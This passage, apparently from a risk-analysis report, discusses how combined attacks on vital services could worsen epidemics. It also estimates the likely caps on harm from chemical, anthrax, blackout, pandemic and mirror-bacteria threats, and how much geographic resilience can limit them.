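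Patel and colleagues warn that attackers could also target the response itself, by trying to confuse it or by disrupting a few services on which many others depend. Growing enough food requires fertilizer, for example, and making fertilizer requires electricity. If an epidemic keeps enough people in one of these services from working, their absence can weaken the response and make the epidemic worse.

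Even the plan to produce a vaccine within 100 days assumes that factories and the services they use keep running. Protecting their workers may also be difficult. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) concludes that existing stockpiles and the world's factories probably couldn't supply enough protective equipment for vital sectors in an extreme pandemic.

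An enemy could also combine attacks, for example by cutting off power during an epidemic, which would make every defense that needs electricity fail at once. A month-long blackout could cause a lapse that takes ten months to undo.

Combined attacks are harder to carry out, which gives defenders some protection. If a group has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of two attacks and the outcomes are independent, it has a 1% chance of succeeding at both. It would also need a wider range of skills and probably more people, any of whom could give the plot away. But a storm could cause the same blackout, so backup power for the most important defenses is worth having even if combined attacks are unlikely.

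### Likely caps in each domain

| Threat | What limits the harm from one attack | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical | The amount that someone can release and the number of people nearby | Good, from physics and past disasters |
| Anthrax | The number of people exposed and how quickly they get antibiotics | Fair, but mostly from models |
| Power outage | How long it lasts and how much backup power people have | Good for days, poor for months |
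| Contagious pathogen | The number infected before R falls below 1, or most of the population if it never does | Good for the threshold, poor for the defenses against extreme pathogens |
| Mirror bacteria | No known practical defense | Theoretical only |

Harm from chemical attacks has the most dependable cap, because the cap holds even if every alarm and evacuation plan fails. It varies from site to site, but Bhopal, with up to 20,000 deaths over two decades, indicates the scale. Danzig judges that biological and nuclear attacks can do about ten times as much harm as chemical attacks, cyberattacks or conventional explosives. For contagious diseases, that ratio could be far too low.

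The size of an anthrax release limits how many people it can kill, but that limit may be high, as in the earlier model of an attack on a large city. The only large real release that Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe killed at least 66 people, so there is little evidence of how well a city's plans would work at the scale of the model. Repeated attacks, or "reload", are also a serious problem because each one uses up antibiotics.

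The power outages in Texas, Spain and Berlin provide good evidence about the first few days of a blackout, when several hundred people may die in a bad case. No wealthy country has had a nationwide blackout lasting months, so nobody knows how many people would die once water, fuel and food deliveries failed. A shortage of transformers could make such a blackout possible.

The governments that held COVID-19 below the threshold for long periods often used strict controls on movement, and the virus killed a small share of the people it infected. Nobody has shown that clean air and respirators could do the same against a pathogen as contagious as measles. Patel and colleagues conclude that defending against their extreme scenarios "should not be considered impossible." That is a reasonable reading of their calculations, but it falls far short of a tested cap on the worst outcomes, even if AI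 helps design countermeasures.

Even without an effective defense, a pandemic might not kill everyone. The disease would have to reach remote communities and overcome rare genetic resistance, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that natural evolution may favor milder strains. But the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after exposure to European diseases. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, finds it unclear whether a pandemic could plausibly cause human extinction.

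Geography can also cap the worst outcomes, since an island that closes its borders in time may keep a pathogen out. But *No Place to Hide?*, which compares places by their resilience to pandemics, large cyberattacks, damage to power grids and other catastrophes, finds that nowhere is resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but even it depends on international trade. That dependence matters after an attack on the grid, because a country that has lost its transformers may need to import new ones.
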